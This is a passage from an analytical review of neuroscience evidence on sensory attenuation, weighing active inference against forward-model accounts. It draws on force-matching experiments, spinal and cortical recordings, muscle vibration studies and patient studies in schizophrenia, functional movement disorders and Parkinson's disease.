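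People's direct matches did vary more than their slider matches in every data set. Stronger presses are less steady, so Valè and colleagues also compared direct and slider matches of the same average force. The direct matches still varied more, although the evidence was inconclusive in one group of 19.

Another explanation is that people press less steadily with a finger than they move a slider. Valè and colleagues reply that they averaged the force over half a second, which smooths out much of the unsteadiness. They add that older people move less steadily than younger people, but their attenuation varied no more. Older people also attenuated more strongly, with a factor of 1.97 against 1.45 in the young adults, so age does not worsen every part of the process. People with schizophrenia attenuated less than healthy people of the same age.

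Valè and colleagues think division requires a precise prediction of how strong the touch will be, whereas subtraction could work with a rough expectation that some touch is coming. This seems doubtful, because the brain can divide every force by 1.61 just by turning down the gain on touch by a fixed proportion, without knowing the force in advance. The division is good evidence about the form of attenuation, but it doesn't show that the brain predicts the specific force.

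An older experiment with 16 people offers a test of whether activity or touch in the right finger dulls sensation in the left. A motor doubled, preserved or halved the force of the right finger before passing it to the left. To produce the same force on the left finger, participants had to press four times as hard when the motor halved the force as when it doubled it. If activity or touch in the right finger dulled sensation in the left, harder pressing should have caused more attenuation. The estimated attenuation factors were 1.19 when the motor doubled the force, 1.20 when it preserved it and 1.18 when it halved it.

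These averages are very similar, but a sample of 16 people is too small to show that they are the same. The interval for the difference between the two extreme conditions runs from about -0.18 to 0.15, while the whole effect is only about 0.19 above a factor of 1. If attenuation grew in direct proportion to the pressing force, the factors might be about 1.1 and 1.4. The data exclude a difference that large, but a weaker dependence on the pressing finger is still possible. The experiment also had no slider condition, so Valè and colleagues had to use slider estimates from the main data set. These estimates affect the overall level of the factors more than the comparison between them.

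### What a fall in precision would predict

Lower sensory precision resembles division in one special case. Applied to a felt force, the precision-weighted average from the one-joint example is

$$\text{felt force} = w\,s + (1-w)\,\eta, \qquad w = \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_s+\pi_p}$$

where $s$ is now the sensed force and $\eta$ the expected one. If the person expected no force at all, $\eta$ would be 0 and the felt force would be $w$ times the real one. A $w$ of 0.62 would reproduce the 38 per cent loss at every force.

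But a person who presses on her own finger expects roughly the force she gets. When $\eta$ and $s$ are nearly equal, their average is close to both, whatever the weights. Lowering the precision of touch therefore doesn't make the force feel weaker, which is why Brown and colleagues had to assume that people report the lower edge. Valè and colleagues call that assumption ad hoc and say it conflicts with the wider research on perception. In their data, the force is also reduced by a constant factor, which the lower edge gives only if uncertainty grows in proportion to the force. For a reduction of 38 per cent, the edge has to lie 0.38 newtons below a force of 1 newton and 1.14 newtons below a force of 3 newtons. In the simulation, precision falls on a logarithmic scale as the believed force rises, which need not make uncertainty proportional to force.

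The extra variability is even harder to derive. Lowering the weight on a noisy signal makes the estimate steadier. Suppose that sensory noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 newtons and the prediction is the same on every trial. If $w$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the standard deviation of the felt force drops from 0.27 to 0.03 newtons. For it to rise instead, the predictions have to vary more than the sensations. If the predictions had a standard deviation of 0.4 newtons, the same change in $w$ would raise the standard deviation of the felt force from 0.27 to 0.36 newtons. An active inference account can include that assumption, but it then attributes the variability to noisy predictions, as Valè and colleagues do.

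The result could also arise in other ways. The brain could lower precision by adding noise to the sensory signal, which would make responses vary more. As Valè and colleagues point out, it could equally become less certain without added noise, and the theory allows either. The estimated precision might also change from trial to trial, which would shift the lower edge too. So an account based on lower precision is compatible with the extra variability but did not predict it.

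The two theories also disagree about what attenuation is for. Valè and colleagues think it serves to make self-made sensations less prominent, with the variability as a side effect. In active inference, attenuation allows movement, and the weaker feeling is a side effect. The force-matching data favour Valè and colleagues' explanation of the weaker feeling, but the experiments don't test whether the brain also has to discount signals from the pressing arm before the arm can move.

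### Weakened or sharpened

Some researchers dispute that action weakens predicted touch at all. On their view, called the sharpening account, the brain treats predictions from its own actions like any other expectation. For example, a person at the North Pole expects polar bears, so a vague white shape looks more like one. Expected signals should therefore become clearer and, if anything, stronger.

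Emily Thomas and colleagues supported it in 2022 with a version of the tapping experiment in which the active finger never touched anything. Taps on the passive finger felt stronger when participants moved than when they prepared the movement but held it back on a signal. Clare Press, Thomas and Daniel Yon have since argued that the usual weakening results from gating. When the two fingers meet, the touch on the active finger may dull sensation in the passive one.

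Job and Kilteni (2023), in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, suspected that withholding a prepared movement, as the comparison condition required, might itself weaken touch and so make an ordinary touch seem strong by comparison. They added a condition in which participants relaxed both hands and received the taps. In their first experiment, with 30 people, taps felt weaker than this baseline when the fingers made contact and about the same when the active finger never touched anything. The data were about 3.5 times as likely if movement without contact had no effect as if it had one. Precision did not differ significantly between the conditions, as in Kilteni and Ehrsson's earlier experiment.

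The second experiment, with 30 new people, added the trials on which participants had to hold back from moving. Taps felt stronger when participants moved without contact than when they held back, which repeats the finding of Thomas and colleagues. But taps during movement felt no stronger than they did at rest, the baseline. The apparent strengthening arose because touch felt weaker than baseline when participants held back. In a third experiment, self-made touch felt weaker whether or not the two hands made contact, so contact could not have been the cause. An earlier experiment that Valè and colleagues cite supports this conclusion, because touch on the passive finger did not feel weaker when a machine touched both fingers at once.

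Job and Kilteni's second experiment is also relevant to active inference, for reasons largely separate from the dispute. If preparing a movement weakens touch even when the movement never happens, the weakening starts early enough to help a movement begin. This agrees with the experiment in which a magnetic pulse delayed the movement. However, holding back a movement also takes attention, which may leave less for judging a tap.

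For touch, the evidence by 2025 favours weakening. Valè and colleagues treat weakening as the established effect, and *The roles of vision and proprioception in spatial tuning of sensory attenuation*, also from 2025, presents it as the classic example of how predictions about one's own actions change perception. But much of the evidence against sharpening comes from connected groups. Konstantina Kilteni is an author of the 2019, 2022 and 2023 experiments described here and, with Bays and Wolpert, of the 2025 model. A replication of the 2023 experiments by supporters of sharpening would carry more weight than another from the same laboratories.

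The result is also compatible with much of the sharpening account, whose main support comes from vision, where people see weak or ambiguous images more readily when they expect them. A tap of 2 newtons is neither weak nor ambiguous. Expectation could help a person identify a faint signal, and the brain could still attenuate a strong one that it registers as self-produced.

### Sounds and other people's actions

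With sounds, experimenters can also compare a participant's own action with someone else's, because both people hear the same tone. But a participant who presses a key knows exactly when the tone will come, and many experiments have not separated the effect of this knowledge from the effect of acting. A cue that shows when an external stimulus will arrive also makes the stimulus feel less intense, so self-produced tones may seem quieter partly because people know when to expect them.

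Atsushi Sato reported in 2008 that tones sounded quieter both when participants caused them and when they watched the experimenter do so, even though they knew the watched tones were not theirs. Sato concluded that watching an action engages the observer's own forward model, much as performing it does. In 2011, however, Carmen Weiss, Arvid Herwig and Simone Schütz-Bosbach found in two experiments that people heard their own tones as quieter, but that tones caused by another person sounded as loud as tones caused by a computer.

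Active inference fits the later result better. It proposes that sensory precision stays high while a person watches someone else act, as it did in Friston and Frith's simulated birds when they were not singing. If another person's tones do sound quieter, as Sato found, either that proposal is wrong or something besides precision is responsible. Predictable timing could be the cause, because an observer who sees a finger approach a key knows when the tone will come.

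Even if experiments established whether self-produced tones sound quieter, they would not settle whether the theory correctly explains why an observer stays still. Loudness reflects how the brain treats sound, but the theory's explanation depends on how the brain treats signals from the observer's own muscles.

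## Measurements of muscles, spinal cord and motor cortex during moving and watching

Physiologists can record the signals to and from the muscles in nerves, the spinal cord and the cortex, and active inference has implications for each site. If the theory is right, the signals that the motor cortex sends down should act as targets for reflexes. During a movement, reflex gain should be high and ascending gain low. When the subject only watches a movement, reflex gain should be close to zero.

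The forward-model account is less specific because it leaves open how strong the reflexes are, so it is compatible with many results it would not have predicted.

### Targets or commands

In the visual system, upward connections tend to drive the cells they reach, whereas downward connections mostly modulate them, changing how they respond to other input. Adams and colleagues reasoned that the motor system's downward connections would need to be driving if they carried commands, but would be modulating if they carried predictions. They reviewed recordings from the motor system to see which kind these connections are.

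In three monkeys, 11 to 31 per cent of the neurons projecting to the forelimb area of the primary motor cortex were in the premotor cortex, which lies above it in the hierarchy. Another 1 to 17 per cent were in area 5, a higher sensory area. Yet stimulating area 5 produced responses in 90 per cent of the recorded motor cortex neurons, compared with 30 per cent for the premotor cortex.

Drug experiments gave a similar result. NMDA receptors respond fully only when the cell is already partly excited, so they suit a modulating signal. Blocking them affected only 10 per cent of the motor cortex neurons that responded to input from the primary somatosensory cortex, while blocking the faster receptors suppressed 83 per cent. For input from the supplementary motor area, another higher motor region, each drug affected about 55 per cent. Connections from the cortex to the spinal cord are also weak.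 A single fibre changes a motor neuron's voltage by 25 to 120 microvolts, whereas a connection between two cortical neurons often produces more than 1,000.

These findings are evidence against the idea that motor cortex sets each muscle's activity regardless of context. The forward-model account is compatible with them, because a command can be weak and depend on context. Many weak inputs can also make a motor neuron fire if they arrive together.

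The same figures cast further doubt on the structural shielding of the motor cortex that Shipp and colleagues describe, because they show that the motor cortex receives powerful sensory input. This input is also specific. When an experimenter moved a monkey's forelimb, 152 motor cortex neurons responded, 110 of them to only one joint. Much of the shielding would therefore have to be temporary.

The reflex must also be strong enough to reach the target. *Temporal dynamics of the sensorimotor convergence underlying voluntary limb movement* reports recordings from many sensory nerve fibres in moving animals. In some muscles, the estimated first effect of these fibres combined a stretch reflex with inhibition from the opposing muscle. *Human muscle spindles are wired to function as controllable signal-processing devices* estimates that such feedback contributes about a third of the force of a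 voluntary contraction.

Whether a third is enough depends on the circuit. Adams and colleagues sketch one in which the spindles excite the motor neuron and the descending prediction inhibits it, so a movement starts when the inhibition drops. Most of the excitation would have to come from the spindles, and a third seems too little. In another of their circuits, the cortex excites the motor neuron directly and sensory signals inhibit it. The direct excitation could supply the missing force, but the descending signal could then move the muscle without any sensory input, as a command would.

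### Sensory input to the spinal cord

Presynaptic inhibition can control reflex gain by reducing the transmitter that a sensory nerve fibre releases in the spinal cord. It can weaken one input to a neuron without affecting the others. In work that began in 2003, Kazuhiko Seki and colleagues found that presynaptic inhibition suppressed input from the skin when monkeys moved the wrist, whichever way the wrist moved. If it did the same to input from the muscles, reflex gain would fall just when, according to active inference, it should be high.

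In *Presynaptic gating of monkey proprioceptive signals for proper motor action*, Tomatsu, Kim and colleagues (2023) stimulated 36 sites in the spinal cords of two monkeys with currents too weak to cause a visible twitch. They recorded 77 responses that travelled backwards along the nerve that supplies the muscles that extend the wrist. A larger response meant stronger presynaptic inhibition.

When the monkeys extended the wrist, which shortens these muscles, the inhibition fell during the movement. For flexion, which lengthens the muscles, the inhibition was above its resting level while the monkeys waited to move and while they held the new position. The fall was closer in time to the start of muscle activity than to the start of force, so it probably came from descending signals rather than feedback.

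Less inhibition of sensory input from the shortening muscle raises the reflex gain, as active inference requires. But the first spinal neurons to receive this input pass it on both to reflex circuits and towards the brain. Evidence that the limb is not moving would therefore become stronger along with the reflex, and the brain would have to reduce the gain on the ascending signal further up.

The suppression of input from the lengthening muscle fits a command account at least as well as it fits active inference. When the wrist flexes, the extensors' stretch reflex would resist the movement unless it were suppressed. In active inference, the brain predicts that the extensors will lengthen, so there should be little error and little resistance, though suppression would still help if the prediction were late or inaccurate. Tomatsu and colleagues suggest that a prediction from an internal model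 may be more informative than feedback from the lengthening muscle, an explanation close to the forward-model account.

The monkeys more often failed to hold the extended position on trials in which the inhibition had been weakest, and the input therefore strongest, during the movement. Mice without this inhibition make oscillating forelimb movements, as expected from a strong reflex with delayed feedback, but Tomatsu and colleagues found no oscillation in their monkeys.

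The inhibition also seems to change with the stage of a task rather than from moment to moment. Galán and Baker (2015), in *Pre-Synaptic Inhibition of Afferent Feedback in the Macaque Spinal Cord*, recorded 41 similar responses while two monkeys flexed a finger. Sixteen of the responses changed during the task, but the inhibition did not follow the cycles of a tremor at about 10 hertz.

Presynaptic inhibition also differs somewhat from low precision, because it reduces only the spindle signal, whereas precision multiplies the whole error. If the signal and the prediction are both 10, the error is 0, and halving the precision leaves it at 0. Halving the spindle signal makes the error -5, so the muscle would respond although nothing had moved. Adams and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing that the brain adjusts the gain of both inputs together, but the wrist experiment measured only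 the sensory input.

### Spindles that change before the movement

The nervous system can also change the sensory signal at its source. Papaioannou and Dimitriou (2021), in *Goal-dependent tuning of muscle spindle receptors during movement preparation*, recorded from eight spindle nerve fibres in the forearms of six people. The participants moved a cursor by turning the wrist. One cue showed the target, and a later cue signalled when to move.

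About 80 milliseconds after the target appeared, the fibres began to fire more slowly if the coming movement would stretch their muscle, but their firing did not change detectably if the movement would shorten it. Neither the muscle's length nor its electrical activity had changed, so the most likely cause is the gamma motor neurons, which adjust the spindles' sensitivity.

In a second experiment, a robot jolted the arms of 14 people who were preparing to reach. The stretch reflex in a chest muscle was weaker when the planned reach would stretch that muscle. According to *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses*, the first reflex starts about 25 milliseconds after a stretch, a later one after about 50, and voluntary control after about 100. Even the first reflex, which uses spinal circuits, showed the difference. When a load had made the muscle contract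 before the jolt, only the later reflex showed it.

Papaioannou and Dimitriou also found that slower firing just before the movement went with a faster reach. In the wrist muscles, for each extra impulse per second, the movement reached top speed 3 milliseconds later. This figure is tentative because it comes from so few fibres.

These results confirm that the nervous system sets reflex gain in advance and according to the goal. The gain fell in the muscle that was about to lengthen. Active inference needs a high gain in the muscle that is about to shorten, but that muscle's spindles showed no clear change. The reduced inhibition in the monkeys' spinal cords could provide that gain. If it does, the nervous system sets reflex gain separately for each muscle and by more than one mechanism.

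A less sensitive spindle also sends a weaker signal to the brain. Like the loss of precision for touch on a moving arm, this weakens the objection that movement depends on a false belief, but only for the lengthening muscle.

The forward-model account is compatible with the tuning of the spindles but does not predict it. Papaioannou and Dimitriou think internal models probably guide the tuning, but that the nervous system does more than compare predicted with actual sensations. Active inference allows for gamma motor neurons that set gain, but its usual claim that reflex gain is high during action does not specify the difference between the two muscles.

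### What reaches the cortex

To measure the ascending signal, researchers often give a mild shock to a nerve in the arm and record the brain's response from the scalp. Limanowski and colleagues cite experiments in which this response shrank before the muscles became active, early enough to help start a movement. But the response also shrinks during passive movement, when the person has no intention to protect from evidence that the body is still. At least part of the suppression must therefore have another cause.

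The suppression seems to occur after the signal arrives in the cortex. *Sensory gating and suppression of subjective peripheral sensations during voluntary muscle contraction* reports that a steady pinch suppressed a response that occurs about 25 milliseconds after the shock. The earlier response, at about 20 milliseconds, marks the signal's arrival in the primary somatosensory cortex and does not seem to shrink during movement. The pinch also made spinal motor neurons more excitable.

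That combination resembles a low ascending gain with a high reflex gain. But the excitability test sends a signal backwards along the motor fibres, bypassing the sensory ones, so it does not measure the reflex itself. A steady pinch also differs from the start of a movement, when attenuation is most necessary under the theory.

Another method comes closer to testing whether something shields the motor cortex. A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes a muscle twitch, and a shock to a nerve in the arm just beforehand normally makes the twitch smaller. In *Short-Latency Afferent Inhibition Modulation during Finger Movement*, Asmussen, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) found that the shock reduced the twitch less both before and during a finger movement. They attributed the change before movement mainly to reduced inhibition in the cortex.

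Sensory input has less influence on the motor cortex's output at about the time active inference requires. But the shock carries no information about the finger's position, and the effect also appeared when the experimenters stimulated a skin nerve. The nervous system may simply be releasing the motor cortex from inhibition so that it can send a command.

A copy of the motor command cannot predict a shock from an experimenter, just as it cannot predict an experimenter's touch, so defenders of the forward model again need sensory gating as a separate process to explain the weaker response. Low precision would explain the weaker response during active movement without a separate process, but it would not explain the weaker response during passive movement.

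### Cells that fire while the monkey watches

Pyramidal tract neurons carry signals from the cortex towards the spinal cord. Some of them respond when a monkey only watches a movement, which suggests that watching affects more than the higher areas of the brain. In *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties*, Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues (2009) tested 64 of these neurons in two monkeys. About half changed their firing while the monkey watched an experimenter grasp an object between finger and thumb. Seventeen stopped firing completely, although they were active when the monkey itself grasped food.

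Vigneswaran, Philipp and colleagues (2013), in *M1 Corticospinal Mirror Neurons and Their Role in Movement Suppression*, recorded 132 such neurons in the hand area of the primary motor cortex, again in two monkeys. While the monkey watched a grasp, its arm, hand and finger muscles showed no activity, but 38 of the neurons fired faster and 27 slowed down or stopped. When the monkey itself grasped, the 38 were about twice as active as during watching, and the 27 fired faster instead of slower.

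Kraskov, Philipp and colleagues (2014) later studied three monkeys in *Corticospinal mirror neurons*. They found mirror-like activity in 52 per cent of corticospinal neurons in the premotor cortex and 58 per cent of those in the primary motor cortex. Signals about a watched action therefore reach the spinal cord, so something else must keep the hand still.

### Low precision, inhibition or too little drive

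Shipp and colleagues propose that the neurons that fire faster carry a prediction of the grasp, and those that fall silent carry its precision. The second group would normally raise the reflex gain, so their silence would keep the prediction from moving the hand. But neurons that drive the muscles would also fire during a grasp and fall silent when the hand had to stay still, so the firing pattern alone cannot show that the second group carries precision.

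Kraskov and colleagues speculate that the silence helps to inhibit the monkey's own movement. Such inhibition need not involve precision, because a motor neuron that loses some of its usual input is less likely to fire, whatever that input represents.

The hand may also stay still because too little excitation reaches the motor neurons. Suppose each of the 65 responsive neurons in the primary motor cortex adds 1 unit of extra drive during a grasp. While the monkey watches, 38 of them add half a unit each, or 19 in total. If the other 27 each subtract half a unit, the net extra drive is 5.5 units instead of 65, which could easily be too little to contract a muscle. The equal contributions are an assumption, but the example shows that the hand could stay still without any change in reflex gain.

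*Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex* calls this explanation reasonable but warns that it may be too simple. Many pyramidal tract neurons also fire less when the monkey itself moves, so adding up their activity doesn't show whether a muscle will contract. Most such experiments require the monkey to keep still, and the neurons' silence may therefore reflect the effort to withhold a movement rather than the watching itself.

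If the 38 neurons carry a prediction, active inference can explain the stillness only if reflex gain is also very low, because a half-strength prediction would ordinarily produce part of a grasp. If they carry a command, a half-strength command may produce no movement if it stays below the motor neurons' threshold.

Testing the reflex itself could distinguish between the explanations. In the table, the response at rest is 1 for a weak tap on a tendon and 3 for a strong tap. The sizes of the changes are invented.

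| Explanation | Change while watching | Weak tap | Strong tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision | Reflex gain halves | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Plain inhibition | Drive falls by 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Too little drive | Drive rises by 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Active inference requires a much larger fall in gain than this, enough to nearly abolish both responses. Real motor neurons have different thresholds, so inhibition could also change how steeply the response rises with the strength of the tap. Even so, a normal or stronger reflex in a muscle used for the watched action would be hard to reconcile with a reflex gain near zero.

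Experiments with magnetic pulses give some indirect evidence about people. *Evidence for a sensorimotor prediction in action observation* cites a finding that watching someone move the index or little finger sideways makes the route from the observer's motor cortex to the matching muscle more excitable. If the reflex gain multiplied every effect of a descending signal, a gain near zero should make the muscle respond less to a pulse. But the gain could still be near zero if the cortex has become excitable enough to compensate, or if the pulse reaches the motor neurons by a direct route that the gain does not control. Because the pulse tests the cortex and the spinal cord together, it can't show whether the gain is near zero.

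In an experiment described in the same paper, the muscle responded more strongly to the pulse when the watched movement was less like the observer's own way of moving. If the observer's motor system were simply copying the movement, we would expect the opposite. An error signal would explain the result, but both active inference and the forward-model account include one.

The corticospinal recordings do not favour either theory. An observer with a forward model could work out the command behind a grasp and send a weak version of it towards the spinal cord. Shipp and colleagues, however, predict more specifically that area 3a of the somatosensory cortex also contains neurons that fall silent during watching. Finding them there would support the proposed anatomy, but researchers would still have to show that the neurons' silence reduces the reflex gain.

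### A vibrating muscle and a watched walk

The vibration experiments in *Evidence for a sensorimotor prediction in action observation* test more directly how an observer treats signals from her own muscles, which recordings of motor cortex output do not show. Nine observers stood beside a 9-metre path and watched a person walk the first 3 metres before goggles blocked their view. They stopped a timer when they thought the walker had reached the end. On some trials, devices vibrated the observers' hamstrings at about 80 hertz, which made them feel that their legs were moving.

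Nine other people walked the path themselves, or imagined walking it, with the same vibration. The table shows how it changed the average times.

| Task during hamstring vibration | Forward walk | Backward walk |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 8.7% shorter | 7.7% longer |
| Imagining walking | 8.3% shorter | 7.6% longer |
| Judging another person's walk | 10.3% longer | 9.2% shorter |

The observers' error was about 0.8 seconds for a forward walk of 7.5 seconds. The proposed explanation for the reversal is that vibration made observers predict a faster forward walk, so the real walker looked slow by comparison and they expected a late arrival. Directly copying the walker's movement would not produce this error.

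The control vibration at 40 hertz had no effect, but only five people received it, too few to rule out a small effect. In another control, vibrating a shin muscle made people sway and feel that they were tilting but did not alter their timing. Distraction is therefore an unlikely explanation, especially since hamstring vibration had opposite effects on forward and backward walks.

In another experiment, with six people, the error disappeared when they saw 6 metres of the walk instead of 3. This fits the idea that vision gradually corrects the prediction. The error also disappeared when the walker went faster, but this result is harder to interpret. According to the paper, the walker matched the speed that observers had indicated under vibration, yet the observers' long time estimates imply a slower walk.

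A forward model predicts the main result at least as well as active inference does. The paper derives its hypothesis from a forward model that combines a simulated command with the current state of the observer's body, and mentions active inference only as an alternative. A generative model that uses proprioception to predict other people's movements would produce the same error.

Vibration changed judgements of another person's walk by about as much as it changed people's own walking. This makes it even harder to suppose that observers give their own proprioception little weight. The two groups did different tasks, so the percentages do not measure the ascending gain directly, but they do not suggest that the gain was much lower during watching.

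Hamstring vibration also tilted people's trunks backwards by about 7 degrees. One way to test whether watching reduces the reflex gain would be to compare this tilt between people watching a walker and people looking at an empty path.

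## Evidence from patients

Some illnesses may change a person's sensory precision, so patients offer another test of the theory. Active inference implies that people with schizophrenia or a functional movement disorder should attenuate the sensation of their own touch too little. It allows two explanations for Parkinson's disease. It also implies that people who have lost proprioception should have great difficulty moving at all.

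### Schizophrenia

Some people with schizophrenia are convinced that someone else is moving their limbs. In 1992, Chris Frith proposed that these delusions of control result from a loss of the efference copy, the copy of a motor command that the brain uses to predict the results of its own actions. Without that prediction, the brain would attribute the results to an outside force. If so, patients' own touch should feel almost as strong to them as a stranger's, and they should be more accurate than healthy people when they try to match a force by pressing on themselves.

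Shergill and colleagues tested this in 2005 with 20 patients and 20 healthy people. They excluded one person from each group whose presses were unrelated to the target force. On average, the patients would have used about 1.4 newtons to match a force of 1 newton by pressing directly on a finger, and the healthy people would have used about 1.8. The groups did not differ significantly when they used a joystick.

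Poor concentration or clumsiness would normally make patients worse at a task, so a general effect of illness is unlikely to explain their greater accuracy. Medication is harder to rule out, because all but one of the patients took antipsychotic drugs. The dose was not significantly correlated with attenuation, but in a sample of 19 a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant, so a weaker one could have been missed.

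The size of the difference is also uncertain. Valè and colleagues reanalysed the same data and estimated an attenuation factor of 1.37 for the patients and 1.71 for the healthy people. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 0.007 to 0.649, so the true difference could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The patients' factor was clearly above 1, so they still had the illusion, though a weaker one.

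Forward-model researchers predicted this result, whereas Brown and colleagues fitted their simulation to it eight years later. The reanalysis poses a small puzzle for the forward-model account, because patients' attenuation varied slightly less from trial to trial, and noisier predictions should make it vary more. The difference may be due to chance. Perhaps patients' brains predict the touch normally but make less use of the prediction.

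Evidence for the link with delusions of control comes mostly from other studies. Most patients in the 2005 study were suspicious or had hallucinations, but Shergill and colleagues did not compare patients with and without delusions of control. DeFreitas (2007), in *Self-Monitoring Impairment and Symptoms of Schizophrenia*, describes an earlier tickling experiment that came closer to this comparison. Patients with hallucinations or delusions of control rated their own strokes as highly as the experimenter's, while psychiatric patients without these symptoms rated their own strokes lower, as healthy people did. Brown and colleagues also cite a finding that healthy people with more delusional beliefs attenuate less. Antipsychotic medication can't explain that finding.

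DeFreitas's own experiment found no deficit. He tested 24 patients, 14 of whom had hallucinations, delusions of control or the belief that someone was inserting thoughts into their minds. Participants squeezed a sensor with one hand and matched the effort with the other, and these 14 did as well as 12 healthy people. But participants produced both squeezes themselves, so the task could not reveal a loss of attenuation. If every self-made force feels 38 per cent weaker, two equal squeezes still feel equal. The groups he chose were also too small to reliably detect anything but large differences.

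In a delusion of control, the patient thinks that someone else is producing the movement. Brown and colleagues' simulated subject instead wrongly inferred a force opposing the movement. Brown and colleagues are tempted to compare this with paranoia, but admit that the comparison overstretches the argument.

They also suggest that patients compensate for overly precise sensation with stronger prior beliefs, possibly through increased dopamine. A patient who failed to compensate would be unable to move, as in catatonia, in which people may hold one posture for a long time. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* uses a similar idea to distinguish lasting traits of schizophrenia from acute states. The traits, some of which also occur in patients' relatives, would come from priors that are weak relative to sensation, and they respond poorly to drugs that block dopamine. Delusions would come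 from the compensation and usually do respond to these drugs.

If the theory is right, a drug that removed the compensation but left sensation too precise should make the delusions fade and movement harder. Antipsychotic drugs do make some patients slow and stiff, but they could do so without affecting sensory precision. Researchers could measure attenuation, delusions and movement in the same patients before and after treatment to see whether they change together as predicted.

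### Functional movement disorders

People with a functional movement disorder have real symptoms, such as weakness, tremor or abnormal postures, without structural damage that would explain them. The symptoms depend on attention and disappear when the patient is distracted, as one would expect of deliberate movements, yet patients say they can't control them. Edwards, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian account of ‘hysteria’*, propose that abnormal attention gives a prediction about movement too much precision relative to sensory evidence, so the body carries it out.

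Brown and colleagues (2013) therefore predicted that these patients should show no force-matching illusion, which they called a strong prediction. Pareés, Brown and colleagues tested 14 patients and 14 healthy people with forces between 1 and 3 newtons (*Loss of sensory attenuation in patients with functional (psychogenic) movement disorders*, 2014). The healthy people used more force when they pressed directly on their own finger than when they operated a robot, but the patients did not.

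This prediction appeared in print before the result and could easily have failed, which makes it better evidence than the schizophrenia simulation. The evidence is less independent than it looks, because Brown, Adams, Pareés, Edwards and Friston co-wrote both papers. The same prediction also follows from the forward-model account, because that account links the sense of having caused a movement to a match between predicted and received sensations.

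In *Sensory Attenuation Assessed by Sensory Evoked Potentials in Functional Movement Disorders*, Macerollo, Chen and colleagues (2015) looked for the same loss in the brain's response to a mild shock at the wrist. They gave shocks to 17 patients and 17 healthy people, at rest and whenever a thumb muscle began to contract. The table shows the response at the start of movement divided by the response at rest.

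| Recording site on the left of the scalp | Healthy people | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.79 | 1.35 |
| Centre | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Further back | 0.77 | 1.05 |

The groups differed significantly at all three sites. The paper's overall test of the group difference contains an error, because an F value of 0.88 can't give the reported p-value of less than 0.001, but the figures for the separate sites are consistent. Shock timing is another possible problem. The shocks came at a steady rate at rest but followed each participant's own pace during movement. If the patients moved less often, the longer gaps between shocks could have enlarged their responses.

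Both experiments deliberately tested hands that had no symptoms. Macerollo and colleagues acknowledge that the missing attenuation could therefore be a lasting trait, or result from another condition the patients have, rather than being part of the movement disorder.

The use of healthy hands also raises a problem for active inference. The patients moved their thumbs when they chose to, without measurable attenuation, so either movement does not require attenuation or unusually precise priors made up for its absence. *A Bayesian Account of the Sensory-Motor Interactions Underlying Symptoms of Tourette Syndrome* suggests that such priors occur at intermediate levels of the motor system, without equally precise priors at higher levels, which could explain why a symptom feels involuntary. But in these experiments the patients moved on purpose, so the higher levels should have been engaged and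 attenuation should have been normal.

*The Moving Rubber Hand Illusion* reports that patients with functional disorders still have an explicit sense of causing their tapping movements. If their sensory attenuation is also too weak when they tap, a loss of attenuation is not enough to make a movement feel involuntary.

Attention could explain the missing attenuation more simply. *Neurobiology of functional (psychogenic) movement disorders* (Edwards, Fotopoulou and Pareés, 2013) lists abnormal attention as one of three main processes in these disorders, alongside abnormal expectations and an altered sense of agency. A patient who concentrates on her hand may feel every touch there more strongly. Experimenters could repeat the force-matching task while distracting the patients. If attention is responsible, the attenuation should return. Active inference predicts this too, because it treats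 attention as high precision, but the result would not show that people need attenuation to move.

The evidence comes from very few people. *The role of sensory attenuation in symptomatic and healthy individuals*, a 2025 review, describes these two experiments as the evidence on functional disorders, and they included at most 31 patients. A larger force-matching study, due to finish in December 2028, will also examine whether attenuation is related to the severity of the disorder, according to a clinical trials website (Syfrah, 2025).

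### Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease lose cells that produce dopamine, and their movements become slow and small. Under active inference, this could be because the brain holds its prior beliefs about movement too weakly or because it fails to attenuate the evidence that the body is still. Brown and colleagues speculated that the priors are weak and that attenuation might be intact.

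Slow movement alone can't show which fault is present, just as a robot's failure to move can't. Force matching could show which it is if people report the lower edge of the 90 per cent confidence interval, as Brown and colleagues assume. In this invented example, a person presses with 2 newtons and expects exactly that force.

| Condition | Sensory precision | Prior precision | Initial belief, as a share of the intended movement | Felt strength of the 2-newton press |
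|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 4 | 12 | 0.75 | 1.59 newtons |
| Weak priors | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.42 newtons |
| Failed attenuation | 12 | 12 | 0.50 | 1.66 newtons |

Both faults hinder movement equally but affect touch in opposite ways. Weak priors make the person less certain of the force, so it feels weaker and the illusion grows. Failed attenuation makes the person more certain of the force, so the illusion shrinks. Medication that strengthened weak priors should therefore reduce the illusion, while medication that restored attenuation should increase it.

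According to the 2025 review, a study of dopamine treatment linked medication with stronger attenuation and more accurate sensory and motor predictions. If the study measured attenuation by how strong a force felt, the result is evidence against the weak-priors explanation and for failed attenuation.

Stronger attenuation of the brain's response to a shock at the start of a movement, however, would fit either fault. In Brown and colleagues' model, a stronger prior would increase the force the agent believes it is producing, which lowers sensory precision and so reduces the brain's response. *Sensory Attenuation in Sport and Rehabilitation* notes that brain responses do not always match how strong a sensation feels.

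Disease severity complicates comparisons between patients because doctors tend to increase the dose as symptoms get worse. A drug that strengthens attenuation could therefore hide a loss caused by the disease. To separate the two effects, researchers need to test the same patients on and off medication.

The theory's account of Parkinson's disease would have been testable only if its proponents had chosen one fault and one measure in advance. Because they did not, they can attribute a weaker illusion to failed attenuation and a normal or stronger one to weak priors.

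Broberg, Thacker and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the lived experience of persistent dizziness*, also apply the idea to persistent dizziness, which they attribute to an initial failure to attenuate signals from the balance organs and other senses. If failed attenuation contributes to delusions, functional symptoms, slow movement and dizziness, the theory also has to explain why one person develops delusions and another dizziness.

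### Moving without proprioception

A few people lose the large sensory nerve fibres that carry proprioception but can still move the affected limbs. Monkeys can also move a limb that has lost sensation. The forward-model account easily explains this, because a command can reach the muscle without sensory feedback. In active inference, however, the reflex has to compare the predicted position with a sensed position, which these patients lack.

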